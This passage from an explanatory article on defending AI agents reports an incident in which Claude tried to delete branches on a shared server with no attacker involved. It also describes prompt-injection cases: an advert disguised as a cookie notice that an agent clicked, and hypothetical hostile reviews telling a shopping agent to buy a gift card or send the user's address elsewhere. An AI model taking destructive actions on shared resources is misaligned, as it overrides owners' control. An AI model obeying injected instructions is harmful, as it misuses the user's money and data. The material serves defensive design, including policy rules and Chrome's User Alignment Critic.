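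Fixed permission rules can't stop an attack that uses an action they permit. In the screen-based version of CaMeL, many programs include a step to close cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it, as the approved program allowed, and opened the attacker's site. Adding a second model to check the first raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent, but the second model still struggled to tell fake notices from real ones.

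Rules about where data came from also do little to prevent an agent's own bad judgement. No attacker was involved when Claude tried to delete branches on a shared server, so a policy that checks only for untrusted data would probably have allowed the deletion.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could have duplicated and inconsistent rules. In Microsoft's system, a developer who adds a server must describe the output of each tool, write code that passes on its labels, and write or choose a policy. If a developer using FIDES forgets to label a tool, the system treats its output as trusted and public, so the mistake weakens the protection without blocking anything.

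If every rule were stricter, the agent would ask for approval more often, and users might become less careful, as the people in Anthropic's experiment did when requests accumulated. A learned check can help with cases too varied for a rule, such as deciding whether a purchase matches the user's request. Tallam and Miller suggest light checks for reading, a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files, and full checks for irreversible actions. A classifier could replace many quick confirmations without weakening the rules for irreversible actions.

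### Chrome's combination of a model and rules

Google uses both kinds of check, which it describes as deterministic and probabilistic layers, to protect the AI agent in its Chrome browser. The learned part is a separate Gemini-based model called the User Alignment Critic, which Google Cloud says is partly inspired by CaMeL. It receives information about a proposed action but not the web page itself, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't fit the user's goal, the critic blocks it, and the agent has to make a new plan or return control to the user.

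The other part limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy shoes, and a hostile review contains an instruction to buy a gift card from the same shop. The site rule would allow the purchase because the agent needs to use the shop, but the critic could block it because the user didn't ask for a gift card. If another review contained an instruction to enter the user's address on an unrelated site, the site rule would block that action even if the critic wrongly approved it.

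The critic can only block actions, so its errors can't give the agent access to a site that the rules forbid. It has to run before each action, so faster inference would shorten the user's wait.
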